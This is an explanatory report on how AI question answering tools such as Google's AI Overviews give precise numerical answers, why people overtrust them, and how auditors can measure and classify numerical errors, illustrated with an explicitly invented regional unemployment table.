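# When a question answering system gives the public a precise number: reliability, overtrust and safer design

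## From a list of documents to a single number

A question answering system is software that answers questions asked in ordinary language, whereas a traditional search engine returns a list of documents. Someone who types "what is the unemployment rate in my region?" gets back a sentence containing a figure. Search engines, chatbots and the assistants on government websites all do this now. Most of them read the sources and write the reply using a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to predict the next word.

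The first web search engines compiled sources that matched a query, and users had to read them to find an answer. Engineers then built engines that could recommend one best source, and later ones that could extract an answer from it. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), an essay on this history, acknowledges that users seem to prefer direct answers but argues that the drawbacks for both users and developers are greater than they first appear.

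The most familiar current example is Google's AI Overviews, short summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. A custom version of Gemini, Google's LLM, writes them from web pages that it retrieves using Google's ranking system, and each summary links to its sources.

### How often people meet direct answers

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending US queries to Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was much higher for queries phrased as questions (64.7%) than for the rest (9.5%). It was 60.6% for queries that began with "what" and 84.3% for those that began with "how".

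Only 4,198 of the queries were questions, and about half of all queries were about sport, so the 13.7% depends heavily on what trends on Google. If half of the queries had been questions, the same two rates would have produced an overall figure of about 37%.

Other counts differ for similar reasons. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the real browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found an Overview on about 18% of their searches. In *Is AI Replacing Search?* (2026), the web traffic company Similarweb puts the share at more than 40% of US searches, up from roughly a third a year earlier. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports the highest of these rates, 97.0%, for 499 English test queries that the researchers chose themselves. All of these rates cover both numeric and non-numeric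 answers. The 64.7% is probably the most useful comparison for someone building a public tool into which people will type whole questions.

AI answers reach many people in any case. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found Overviews in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. When asked in February 2026 whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% of US adults said they did, and another 10% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). People also get direct answers from chatbots, and Google's Gemini app alone passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026 (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

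### One question, step by step

The small table below helps show where a single number comes from. The table, Region North and the statistics office given as the source of the data are all invented.

**Unemployment in Region North (invented data)**

| Year | Ages | Unemployment rate | Margin of error | Unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 and over | 5.2% | 0.6 points either way | 48 thousand |
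| 2025 | 16 to 24 | 12.9% | – | – |
| 2024 | 16 and over | 4.7% | 0.6 points either way | – |

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that is out of work. Statistics offices usually estimate it from a survey of part of the population, so the rate has a margin of error. For 2025, the plausible range is 4.6% to 5.8%.

Now suppose a user asks, "What is the unemployment rate in Region North?"

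The system first has to interpret the question. The user has named a measure and a place but no year or age group, so the system must fill both in, most likely with the latest year and everyone aged 16 and over. These defaults are sensible, but they are still guesses, and the user may never learn that the system made them.

Next, the system has to find a document or table. This is trivial with one table, but a real statistics office publishes thousands. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,030 English and 1,211 Dutch tables from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. Some of the tables have more than 1,200 columns. For 33% of the English questions, a plain keyword search returned every table needed in its top five results. A search model they trained for the task did so for 65%.

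Several tables may also hold a figure under the same label. In the Dutch data, "green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another. Municipalities merge from one year to the next, and the method for calculating electricity prices in the consumer price index changed in 2023. A system that only matches words cannot tell which of these tables to use, so Lageweg and colleagues supply the definitions and units in a separate, linked file that a model can search.

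After finding the table, the system chooses a cell. Region North's table has four figures that could be taken for "the unemployment rate", counting the 48 thousand. The 12.9% is in the same column and year as the 5.2%. A system that picks the 12.9% returns a published, correctly copied number, but it is the rate for young people. This kind of error is hard to spot from outside because nothing about the number looks wrong.

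Some questions then need a calculation. No single table cell answers "How much has unemployment gone up since 2024?" The system can subtract 4.7 from 5.2 and answer "0.5 percentage points", or divide the difference by 4.7 and answer "about 11%". Both answers are right, but they leave quite different impressions. Other calculations, such as adding the percentages of two different measures, make no sense, and the Dutch benchmark marks those as errors.

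In the last step, the system writes the sentence "The unemployment rate in Region North is 5.2%." This sentence omits the year, the age group and the margin of error, which were all available one step earlier.

A worked example from Lageweg and colleagues shows the same steps on real data. The question asks for the average number of students attending small Roman Catholic primary schools during 2003 and 2004. "Small" has to become the office's own category, fewer than 101 pupils, and each category has to become a code such as A041906. The model then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, to select the enrolment figures for the two years and average them. The result, 13,755, is the total number of pupils in all such schools, averaged over the two years. Someone could just as easily read the question as asking for the average size of a small school, which could never be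 above 100.

The benchmark also scores how well the measures and categories in a model's query match the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the English questions, the best model, GPT 6 Sol, scored 0.87 when it was given the right tables and 0.62 when it had to work from the search results. Finding the right tables therefore accounts for much of the lost score. Members of the public may well get worse results than this. The researchers generated the test questions from database queries, and experts checked that each question mentioned everything its query needed, whereas ordinary users leave things out.

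Systems that read web pages follow much the same steps, using passages of text instead of cells. They can also make mistakes at the writing stage. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews.

### What the list showed, and what it cost

If the same user had typed the question into an older search engine, it might have returned three results, also invented for this example: 5.2% in the statistics office's latest release, 4.7% in a newspaper article from the year before, and 12.9% in a youth charity's report. The user would have seen who published each figure and when and, more usefully, that the figures disagreed. A couple of clicks would have shown that the newspaper's figure was for a different year and the charity's was for a different age group. Someone who reads only "5.2%" can't tell that other sources give different figures.

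Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, list three advantages of traditional search: direct access to the source, cues about the publisher, and the ability to see whether sources agree. They also note that people have to open several pages, find the relevant passage in each and combine the information themselves. Long or complicated queries often return poor results, so users have to break them into simpler ones.

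The burden is even heavier with official statistics. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) describes the data as large, complex and full of specialist terms, which keeps many people from using it at all. A list also protects only those who read it, so a hurried user who clicks the newspaper article and stops there gets last year's rate.

A direct answer saves effort. When Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare cars, those with an LLM-based search tool finished faster, typed fewer queries and enjoyed the experience more, although they also tended to accept the tool's mistakes. It is less clear that people feel the benefit in everyday searching. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% but left users no more satisfied. The car task involved comparing two cars on a ratio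 of two measurements, which takes several ordinary searches, so there was more time to save. A person who wants one unemployment rate may save only a few seconds.

Few people follow the links beside an answer, although these could give back what the list offered. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview (counting up to three sources per Overview). They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with an Overview (26% against 16%). The data were observational, and Overviews may appear for questions that need less follow-up. But the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording and length of the query and for each person's habits, and the field experiment's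 results were in the same direction.

But a missing click is weak evidence of a problem, because the person who left may have had a good answer. To tell whether something went wrong, we need to know both whether the answer was right and what the person did with it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a user's belief that an answer or a system is right, and studies usually measure it with a survey scale. Reliance is acting on an answer, and it is measured by what the user decides or does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right answers.

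People can easily rely on a system without trusting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, someone with a form due soon may enter the 5.2% even if they doubt it.

Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the answer. Take a user who wants the overall rate for Region North in 2025:

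| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** (5.2%) | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** (12.9%) | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance means acting on a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A genuine figure still counts as wrong if it doesn't answer the question asked, so a figure for 16-to-24-year-olds belongs in the bottom row.

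Underreliance and overreliance have separate rates. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Users accept 81 of the right answers and reject 9, so the underreliance rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. They accept 6 of the 10 wrong answers, so the overreliance rate is 60%. Users make the correct choice 85 times in 100, but someone who looked only at that total might miss the high overreliance rate.

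Published rates do not always use this definition. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, puts overreliance at 1.7%, but it counts only cases in which people dropped a right answer for a wrong one. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. That design suits a doctor reading a scan, but a member of the public who asks for an unemployment rate usually has no first answer to abandon. The broader definition, the share of all wrong answers that users accept, fits that case better.

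Some systems attach a confidence level to their answers. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a system marks 200 answers as 90% confident, 180 of them should be right. If only 140 are, the system is overconfident, even if each answer looks good on its own. A well-calibrated system would still get 20 of the 200 wrong, and those answers would carry the same 90% label as the correct ones.

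## Why people believe a precise number

When a system shows no confidence level, users have to judge how far to believe its answer, and one of the few clues on the screen is the number itself. Precision is how finely a number divides the scale, so 5.2% is more precise than "about 5%". Precision is separate from accuracy, and the vaguer answer is more likely to be right, because "about 5%" covers anything from roughly 4.5% to 5.5%, while "5.2%" covers a much narrower range. People still tend to find the precise figure more convincing, and psychologists have offered three explanations.

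### What listeners expect of a speaker

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that unspoken rules, which he called maxims, guide conversation. A cooperative speaker stays relevant, avoids needless complexity, gives as much information as the listener needs but no more, and says only what they know to be true. Speakers often break these rules, but listeners interpret what they say as if they were trying to follow them. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, apply these rules to figures.

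If a colleague says that unemployment is 5.2%, the listener assumes that the colleague has seen a figure with a decimal and thinks the decimal is worth mentioning, because someone with only a rough idea would have said "about 5%". The listener has not checked the figure and is relying entirely on this assumption.

Zhang and Schwarz give the example of two sports fans who report a marathon's winning time, one as 2 hours 48 minutes and the other as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. In a pilot study with 45 people, 82% thought the second report was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind. Neither fan mentions the runner-up, but listeners infer a tight race because hundredths of a second would otherwise be strange to report.

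If this account is right, precision should lose its influence once listeners stop assuming that the speaker is cooperative and competent. In earlier work, Zhang and Schwarz found that people treated a duration of "120 minutes" as more exact and reliable than "2 hours", but that the difference disappeared when they had reason to doubt the speaker's honesty or knowledge of the subject.

Precision also has to be relevant to the question to have an effect. In another experiment, Zhang and Schwarz told 104 people that the basketball player LeBron James, then fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. People who saw 50.2% guessed 47.3% for the player ranked eighth, and those who saw 50% guessed 41.0%. For the player ranked 108th, the decimal made no reliable difference. A follow-up with 70 students added a group who got no figure for James. They guessed 42%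 for the 108th player, while the students who got a figure guessed 32.5% or 34.0%, depending on the version. A number can therefore influence people's guesses considerably even when its decimal has no effect, and rounding it removes only the decimal's additional influence.

### Precision as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested whether people take precision as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013) reports that 187 undergraduates read ten questions with other people's answers and estimated how confident each person had been. Some answers were precise ("2,611 miles") and others were round ("2,600 miles"). The students thought the people who gave precise answers were more confident.

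In a second study, researchers paid 163 people to play a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess what products cost. Audience members suggested prices, some round ($60) and some precise ($63), and the players chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had suggested precise prices. This choice is closer to reliance than a survey rating is, although the players were choosing an adviser, not deciding whether a particular figure was right. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out precision's obvious weakness as a cue, which is that a charlatan can also give precise numbers.

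Between honest people, though, precision is a reasonable cue to accuracy, because someone who isn't sure tends to round off. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. The number of figures also gave information about accuracy beyond people's stated confidence.

This connection does not hold for software. A question answering system can print whatever digits the table or calculation supplies, even if it had little basis for choosing that table. For Region North, the youth rate and the overall rate both have one decimal place, so the wrong answer looks as reliable as the right one.

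Expertise offers some protection. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* covers five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs who negotiated over things like houses, cars and jewellery. The more precise the opening offer, the more it influenced the amateurs. With experts, extra precision worked up to a point and then backfired, because the experts took it as a sign of incompetence. An economist who saw an unemployment rate of "5.23%" from a survey with a margin of error of 0.6 points might react the same way. Most people who ask a public chatbot for the unemployment rate are amateurs.

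An adviser can also seem competent without giving an exact figure. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* found that people rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure" but not for giving a range or a probability. In all but one of the studies in Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were at least somewhat more likely to follow a forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. Precision may persuade mainly because it suggests that the adviser knows the subject, and a range can suggest that too.

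### Smaller steps from a precise starting point

The third explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a given figure and adjust it, often by too little. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise anchor than from a round one. The anchors could be almost identical, such as 4 and 3.998, so their values can hardly explain the difference in adjustment.

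Janiszewski and Uy suggest that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. Suppose someone uses Region North's rate to guess the rate in their own town, which they believe is higher. If they start from 5%, they may adjust in whole percentage points, so three steps take them to 8%. If they start from 5.2%, they may adjust in tenths of a point, so even ten steps take them only to 6.2%.

FORRT's atlas of repeat studies lists one replication of *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*. Chandler (2023) repeated one of the paper's experiments and confirmed the central claim, but did not find an interaction that the original had reported.

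For a question answering system, this mechanism matters only when the user adjusts the number. It could affect someone who estimates next year's rate from this year's, or lead someone who suspects the answer is too low to correct it by too little. A person who copies 5.2% straight into a form makes no adjustment, so the width of the steps doesn't matter.

### When a computer program gives the price

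Zhang and Schwarz's first study suggests that people ignore precision when it comes from a machine. If so, the preceding points might not matter.

The researchers recruited 112 people in the US online and asked them to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive that they sold for either $29.75 or $30. Half of the participants read that this was the current price at a major retailer. The other half chose three shops from a list of five, saw a message that a program was fetching and calculating prices, and a few seconds later read that the average price at those shops was either $29.75 or $30. The researchers then measured how far each person's estimate fell below the price.

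**Average distance between the price shown and the guessed cost**

| Who gave the price | Round price ($30) | Precise price ($29.75) |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer | $8.2 below | $4.7 below |
| A computer program | $7.6 below | $8.1 below |

When the price came from a retailer, people's guesses stayed much closer to the precise figure than to the round one. The gap was $3.50, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. When the price came from a computer program, the gap was small, ran the other way and could easily have been chance. People guessed a cost of about $25 when a retailer stated the precise price and about $22 in the other three cases.

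Zhang and Schwarz conclude that precision matters only when someone has chosen it. A retailer decides how to state a price, whereas a program prints the result. The finding also counts against a finer mental scale as a complete explanation. Participants saw $29.75 in both cases, so if the scale became finer automatically, their guesses should have stayed close to that figure in both.

If this carried over to chatbots, the decimal in "5.2%" would add nothing to an answer's credibility. But the study varied the kind of price as well as its source. The retailer gave its own price, while the program gave an average of three, and averages come out with odd cents whoever calculates them. Participants may have ignored the 75 cents for that reason and not because a computer was involved. A third version, in which a shop assistant averaged the same three prices by hand, would have helped to separate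 these explanations.

The study was also small, with about 28 people in each of the four groups. The difference between the retailer's effect and the program's narrowly passed the conventional 5% threshold (p < .04).

### Whether a chatbot counts as a speaker

The program in that study fetched some prices and displayed an average. A chatbot takes questions and replies in ordinary words, which makes it much easier to treat as someone talking. The Conversation's *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch* (2022) attributes this to habit, because people are so used to fluent language coming from a thinking person that they find it hard to interpret it any other way.

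Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots are speakers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' outputs have meaning, but that chatbots probably lack the intentions Grice described. On his account, a speaker intends to change what a listener thinks by getting the listener to recognize that intention. How users respond to a chatbot's numbers, however, depends on what they assume about the chatbot, and the evidence on those assumptions is mixed.

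In *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024), 40 people played a guessing game with messages that supposedly came from ChatGPT. In a typical round, a player saw a red square, a red circle, a third object and the message "red". The player knew that ChatGPT could have sent "circle" but had no message for "square". A helpful sender who meant the circle would have sent "circle", so "red" points to the square.

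Players divided 100 points among the objects to show what they thought ChatGPT meant. The correct object received 60 points on average, compared with the 50 expected if players were guessing between the two red objects. In an earlier experiment with the same game, the correct object received 71 points when the supposed sender was an adult and 57 when the supposed sender was a four-year-old. Yet players later gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 5 when asked whether ChatGPT was capable of this kind of reasoning. They seemed to think that ChatGPT could choose its words carefully, but not to expect that it had. The game involved no numbers, and the scores for the adult and child come from a separate experiment, but the result gives some support to Zhang and Schwarz's view.

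Other work suggests that people do give machines the benefit of the doubt they usually give other people. According to the preprint *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated*, people believed sentences with an AI label even when they considered the source unreliable. They also accepted the assumptions built into the sentences, much as they did with an unreliable human.

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested 114 people who had to spot faults on four simulated drones with the help of a voice assistant. Some of them heard shortened alerts, such as "battery low" with no drone number, and understood these almost as reliably as complete ones. They may have inferred which drone the assistant meant, as they would with a cooperative speaker, but they could also have remembered the number, because a briefing before each scene had warned them of some of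 the faults.

The most direct evidence against the 2013 exception comes from *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021), which reports five studies of AI recommendations to consumers. Consumers gave better evaluations and were more willing to act when the AI's information was precise than when it was imprecise. Three of the studies provided evidence that precision had this effect by increasing trust. The effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and how good the recommended products were.

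The two sets of results can both be true. An AI that recommends a product acts more like an adviser than a program that averages three prices does. People may also take decimals as a sign that software calculates well, which requires no belief about its intentions. The studies also measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues measured people's evaluations and intentions, while Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people moved from a price. Still, five studies of AI recommendations are probably more useful to a builder than one small study of a price-averaging program, so it seems wiser to assume that decimals do persuade.

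No experiment seems to have compared a precise figure with a round one in an LLM's answer, even in the work of 2025 and 2026. The nearest is *When Precision Backfires* (2026), which looks at how the precision of prices from an AI travel recommender affects tourists' sense of price discrimination. Other recent research deals with wording:

- Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, showed 227 people advice from a chatbot on account security or mask-wearing. "Precise" here meant careful, structured phrasing, as opposed to sympathetic phrasing, and it had only a limited effect on people's trust in the chatbot's competence.
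- Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes an experiment with 24 participants, who rated confident answers as more credible. Some became suspicious when the chatbot sounded too sure, especially if it couldn't back up what it said.
- Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026), in *Believing the Machine*, propose three experiments on confident language in ChatGPT-style answers but have no results yet.

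The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group "5.2%" and another "about 5%" in otherwise identical chatbot answers, make some of the answers wrong, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts.

### A single figure gives no reason to doubt it

Another, simpler explanation for both round and precise numbers is that a person who sees only one figure sees no disagreement. The search results for Region North, by contrast, showed three conflicting rates. To learn that "12.9%" is the youth rate, a person would have to find the statistics office's table, and most people will sensibly not do that for a passing question.

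Users who lack background knowledge can't easily catch a wrong answer by thinking harder. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an LLM's answer and found that people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the answer alone. The researchers believe that participants knew too little about the subject to tell right from wrong. Explanations didn't solve the problem, since even in the best conditions people judged only 60.4% of the answers correctly.

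Apparent confidence also has more influence when accuracy is hard to check. *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) found that confident but wrong advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate they had been. When that feedback was unavailable or costly, people favoured the confident adviser, and they were less likely to check confident advice. People who look up public information often lack such feedback too. Someone given the wrong unemployment rate may never find out, and so may go on trusting the system. If decimals make an answer look confident, they may also discourage people from checking it and finding the mistake.

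### Precise against round, and direct against listed

The claim that people believe a precise number more than a round one is separate from the claim that they believe a direct answer more than a list of sources. The two are easy to confuse because a chatbot usually gives a precise number and a direct answer at the same time.

The claim about precise numbers has good experimental support when the number comes from a person. Several teams have found the effect with different tasks, and at least one replication has succeeded. The support is thinner for software. The results of Kim and colleagues' five studies conflict with those of Zhang and Schwarz's computer condition, and no study tests an LLM's answers directly. Most of these experiments measured guesses, ratings or preferences, so they don't show how many more wrong figures people would act on because of a decimal.

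The evidence about how people behave with direct answers is better. Spatharioti and colleagues found that people comparing cars accepted an LLM-based tool's mistakes, and Chapekis and colleagues found that very few people click on the sources cited in an AI Overview. But these findings mainly show that people check direct answers less, which doesn't necessarily mean they believe them more. Li and Aral found that people trust identical text less when it has an AI label.

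The two claims also call for different remedies. If "5.2%" sounds more certain than a survey with a margin of 0.6 points can justify, the system can round it. Rounding may have other benefits. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that readers of news stories estimated the exact values better after seeing round ones. But if the system has picked the youth rate by mistake, "about 13%" misleads the user as badly as "12.9%".

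## Auditing how often the numbers are wrong, and in what way

Rounding a figure fixes a different fault from finding the right table, so a builder needs to know which mistakes a system makes and how often. The usual way to find out is an audit, in which the auditor asks the system a set of questions, compares each reply with the correct answer, and sorts the wrong replies by type of error.

### Types of numerical error

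The invented table for Region North illustrates the common types of error. The correct figures are 5.2% for 2025 and 4.7% for 2024, and 48 thousand people were unemployed in 2025.

**Ways to get Region North's unemployment wrong (invented answers)**

| Type of error | What the user reads | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong row | "The rate is 12.9%." | This is the rate for people aged 16 to 24. |
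| Old year | "The rate is 4.7%." | This is the rate for 2024. |
| Wrong place | "The rate is 6.1%." | This is the rate in a neighbouring region. |
| Wrong unit | "48 people are unemployed." | The table counts people in thousands. |
| Points confused with percent | "The rate rose by 0.5%." | It rose by 0.5 percentage points, or 10.6%. |
| Faulty arithmetic | "The rate rose by 0.7 points." | 5.2 minus 4.7 is 0.5. |
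| Fabricated figure | "The rate is 5.6%." | No source contains this figure. |
| Unwarranted digits | "The rate is 5.23%." | The survey can't support a second decimal. |
| False figure accepted | "The rate hit 7% because factories closed." | The user asked why the rate was 7%, and it wasn't. |

If an answer takes a figure from the wrong row, year or place, or gives it the wrong unit, the number still appears in the published source. An auditor who only checks that the number appears there will pass the answer.

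Percentage points and percent need particular care because the two wordings look similar. A rise of 0.5% would take a rate of 4.7% to about 4.72%, so a reader who knows the difference and trusts the sentence in the table will conclude that the rate barely changed.

To find the cause of a wrong figure, the auditor can look for that figure elsewhere in the table that holds the correct one, then in earlier editions and in the tables for other places. If it isn't there, the auditor can try obvious miscalculations, such as dividing by the wrong year's figure. A figure that none of these explains probably counts as fabricated. The search should stay close to the right table, because a large statistics office publishes so many percentages that a figure like 5.6% is bound to appear somewhere.

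The cause of an error often suggests how to fix it. Old figures may mean the system is searching an outdated copy of the data, and figures from the wrong row may mean it misreads questions or column labels.

### Cases from real tools

One of the clearest examples of AI accepting a false figure comes from the UK consumer organisation Which?. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes how its researchers asked AI tools, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" A person could pay at most £20,000 a year into ISAs, which are tax-free savings or investment accounts.

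ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in more than the tax authority's rules allow. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and the last two also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. The false number came from the user, so an auditor who checks only the figures that a system introduces would find nothing wrong.

A later test by Which?, on money questions, turned up several other types:

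- Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.
- ChatGPT and Gemini said that travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for medical conditions. That was American information, and UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. The researchers had deliberately not mentioned that they were in the UK.
- Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT came up with a product that doesn't exist, and Copilot gave inaccurate rates.

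Most of these questions require looking something up, so they reveal little about faulty arithmetic or confusion between percentage points and percent. An auditor who cares about those errors has to include questions that need a calculation. Product searches also produce wrong figures. For example, Spatharioti and colleagues' search tool gave the wrong cargo space in their car comparison.

The most dangerous case involved medical tests. Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reported that Google had removed some AI Overviews after a Guardian investigation. Experts had called the information about liver function tests "dangerous" and "alarming".

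Patients compare their liver test results with a normal range, the results doctors expect in healthy people. According to the news site Storyboard18, the Overviews did not account for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, so users could wrongly assume that their results were healthy. This is close to a wrong-row error, because the right range depends on the patient, just as the right unemployment rate depends on the age group. The user sees one set of figures and no sign that others exist.

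Google removed the Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. The Guardian then found that rewordings such as "lft reference range" could still bring up a summary. Someone else checked several hours later and got no summary for any of the rewordings they tested. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed two days after the Guardian's report that the two original searches no longer produced an Overview. An auditor who tried one wording once could have concluded that Google had fixed the problem or that it hadn't, depending on the wording and the time.

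### Choosing questions and fixing the answers

An audit should start with questions that people really ask. If the tool is already running, its logs contain them. Before launch, a public body can use search terms from its website or records from its helpline. The auditor should draw questions at random from these sources and keep the original wording, even when it is vague or misspelled.

Questions written by a model are a weaker substitute. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a model write thousands of questions about UK government services for *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They based the style of the questions on real forum posts, because models otherwise tend to write stiff, grammatical questions full of keywords.

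A few questions should contain deliberate mistakes. The consumer group Which? put one such question in each of the four sections of its general test. It also makes sense to include some questions that no available table can answer, since models rarely decline to reply. Each of these two groups needs its own score, because mixing them with the ordinary questions would distort the error rate for those questions.

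Before looking at any replies, the auditor writes down, for each question, the correct answer, the source table, the date and how far a reply may differ from the correct answer. A tax allowance or a benefit payment usually has to be exact. For Region North's unemployment rate, the auditor might accept both "5.2%" and "about 5%".

The audit checks whether the system reported the right figure from the survey. Accepting anything within the survey's margin of error, which describes how far the survey may be from the truth, would let last year's 4.7% pass.

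Some questions have more than one right answer. For example, the rise in unemployment since 2024 can be given in percentage points or as a percent change. An auditor who records only one of these answers will count correct replies as errors.

Reference answers also go out of date. In the money test, Copilot pointed out an upcoming cut to the ISA allowance. If an audit still uses £20,000 as the reference answer after the cut, it will mark correct answers as wrong and outdated ones as right.

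Other figures change within hours. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the pages they cited, those pages supported only 48.2% of claims in the climate category. Many of these Overviews gave temperatures or chances of rain, and the weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Google's figures may well have been right when they appeared. Auditors can avoid this problem by saving the source at the same moment as the reply.

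### Repeating questions and scoring replies

LLMs can give different answers to the same question, and companies change their models and search indexes without notice. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. One of the report's five criteria is consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when people word the question differently.

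In a smaller audit, auditors could ask each question in three wordings on five different days. They should start a fresh session for each attempt so that earlier questions don't influence the reply. Which? used a clean browser for each search, with a fixed computer set-up and a UK internet address, and recorded the searches in text and video.

The auditor also needs to use the settings that users will have. When Which? published its results on money questions, OpenAI replied that its own tests with ChatGPT's search tool switched on had produced different results. Both could be accurate. Someone who opens the free version and types a question gets an answer produced with the default settings, so the auditor should test the free version with those settings.

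Two people should then score at least a sample of the replies without seeing each other's marks. If they often disagree, the scoring rules are too vague. Xu and colleagues checked their automated scoring this way. Two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, settled their few disagreements, and found that 98 of the verdicts were right.

Auditors give each wrong reply an error type and a rating for possible harm. A simple scale might run from a wrong fact that affects no decision, through a loss of time or money that the person can recover, to a lost entitlement, a penalty or a risk to health.

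The size of an error is a poor guide to its harm. Suppose a training grant is open only to regions where unemployment is above 5%. Someone who reads 4.7% will wrongly think that Region North doesn't qualify, while someone who reads 12.9%, a much less accurate figure, will correctly think that it does. The harm rating depends on what people use the answer for, so whoever assigns it should know the service well.

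### Twelve wrong answers out of 300

Suppose an auditor asks 300 randomly chosen questions and gets 12 wrong answers, an error rate of 4%. Five of the 12 are outdated figures, three come from the wrong row, two come from the wrong place, one comes from faulty arithmetic, and one is made up. Updating the data might remove nearly half of the errors.

A different random sample of 300 questions would probably have produced a slightly different count. A 95% interval gives a range for the true error rate, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For small percentages, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

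(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate (0.04), n is the number of questions (300) and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The formula becomes (0.0464 ± 0.0231) ÷ 1.0128, which gives about 2.3% to 6.9%.

If a contract requires an error rate below 5%, this audit doesn't establish that the tool meets that requirement. Four times as many questions would roughly halve the width of the interval, but with 48 wrong answers out of 1,200, the interval would run from about 3.0% to 5.3%, still slightly above the limit at its upper end.

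The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample and that each counts once. Asking the same 300 questions on ten days produces 3,000 replies but no information about questions outside the sample. The auditor can use the first day's replies for the main error rate and report the repeats separately. If the tool gets 12 questions (4%) wrong on the first day and 27 (9%) wrong at least once over the ten days, it is less dependable than the first day's rate suggests.

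An interval also can't correct for a poor choice of questions. If the auditor picked 300 popular questions because their answers were easy to find, the true error rate across all the questions people ask could be well above 6.9%.

### What the published audits found

Five audits from 2025 and 2026 cover the sort of questions the public asks. They vary widely in size and method, and none scores numerical errors as a separate category.

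| Audit | Systems tested | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, general, September 2025 | 6 AI tools | 40 | Overall scores from 55% to 71% |
| Which?, money, 2026 | 5 free AI tools | 15 | Accuracy scores from 58% to 67% |
| Majithia and colleagues, February 2026 | 11 LLMs | 7,355 (500 for the four ChatGPT models) | Average scores from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, March and April 2026 | Google AI Overviews | Trending searches that produced 7,491 checkable Overviews | 11.0% of 98,020 claims lacked support |
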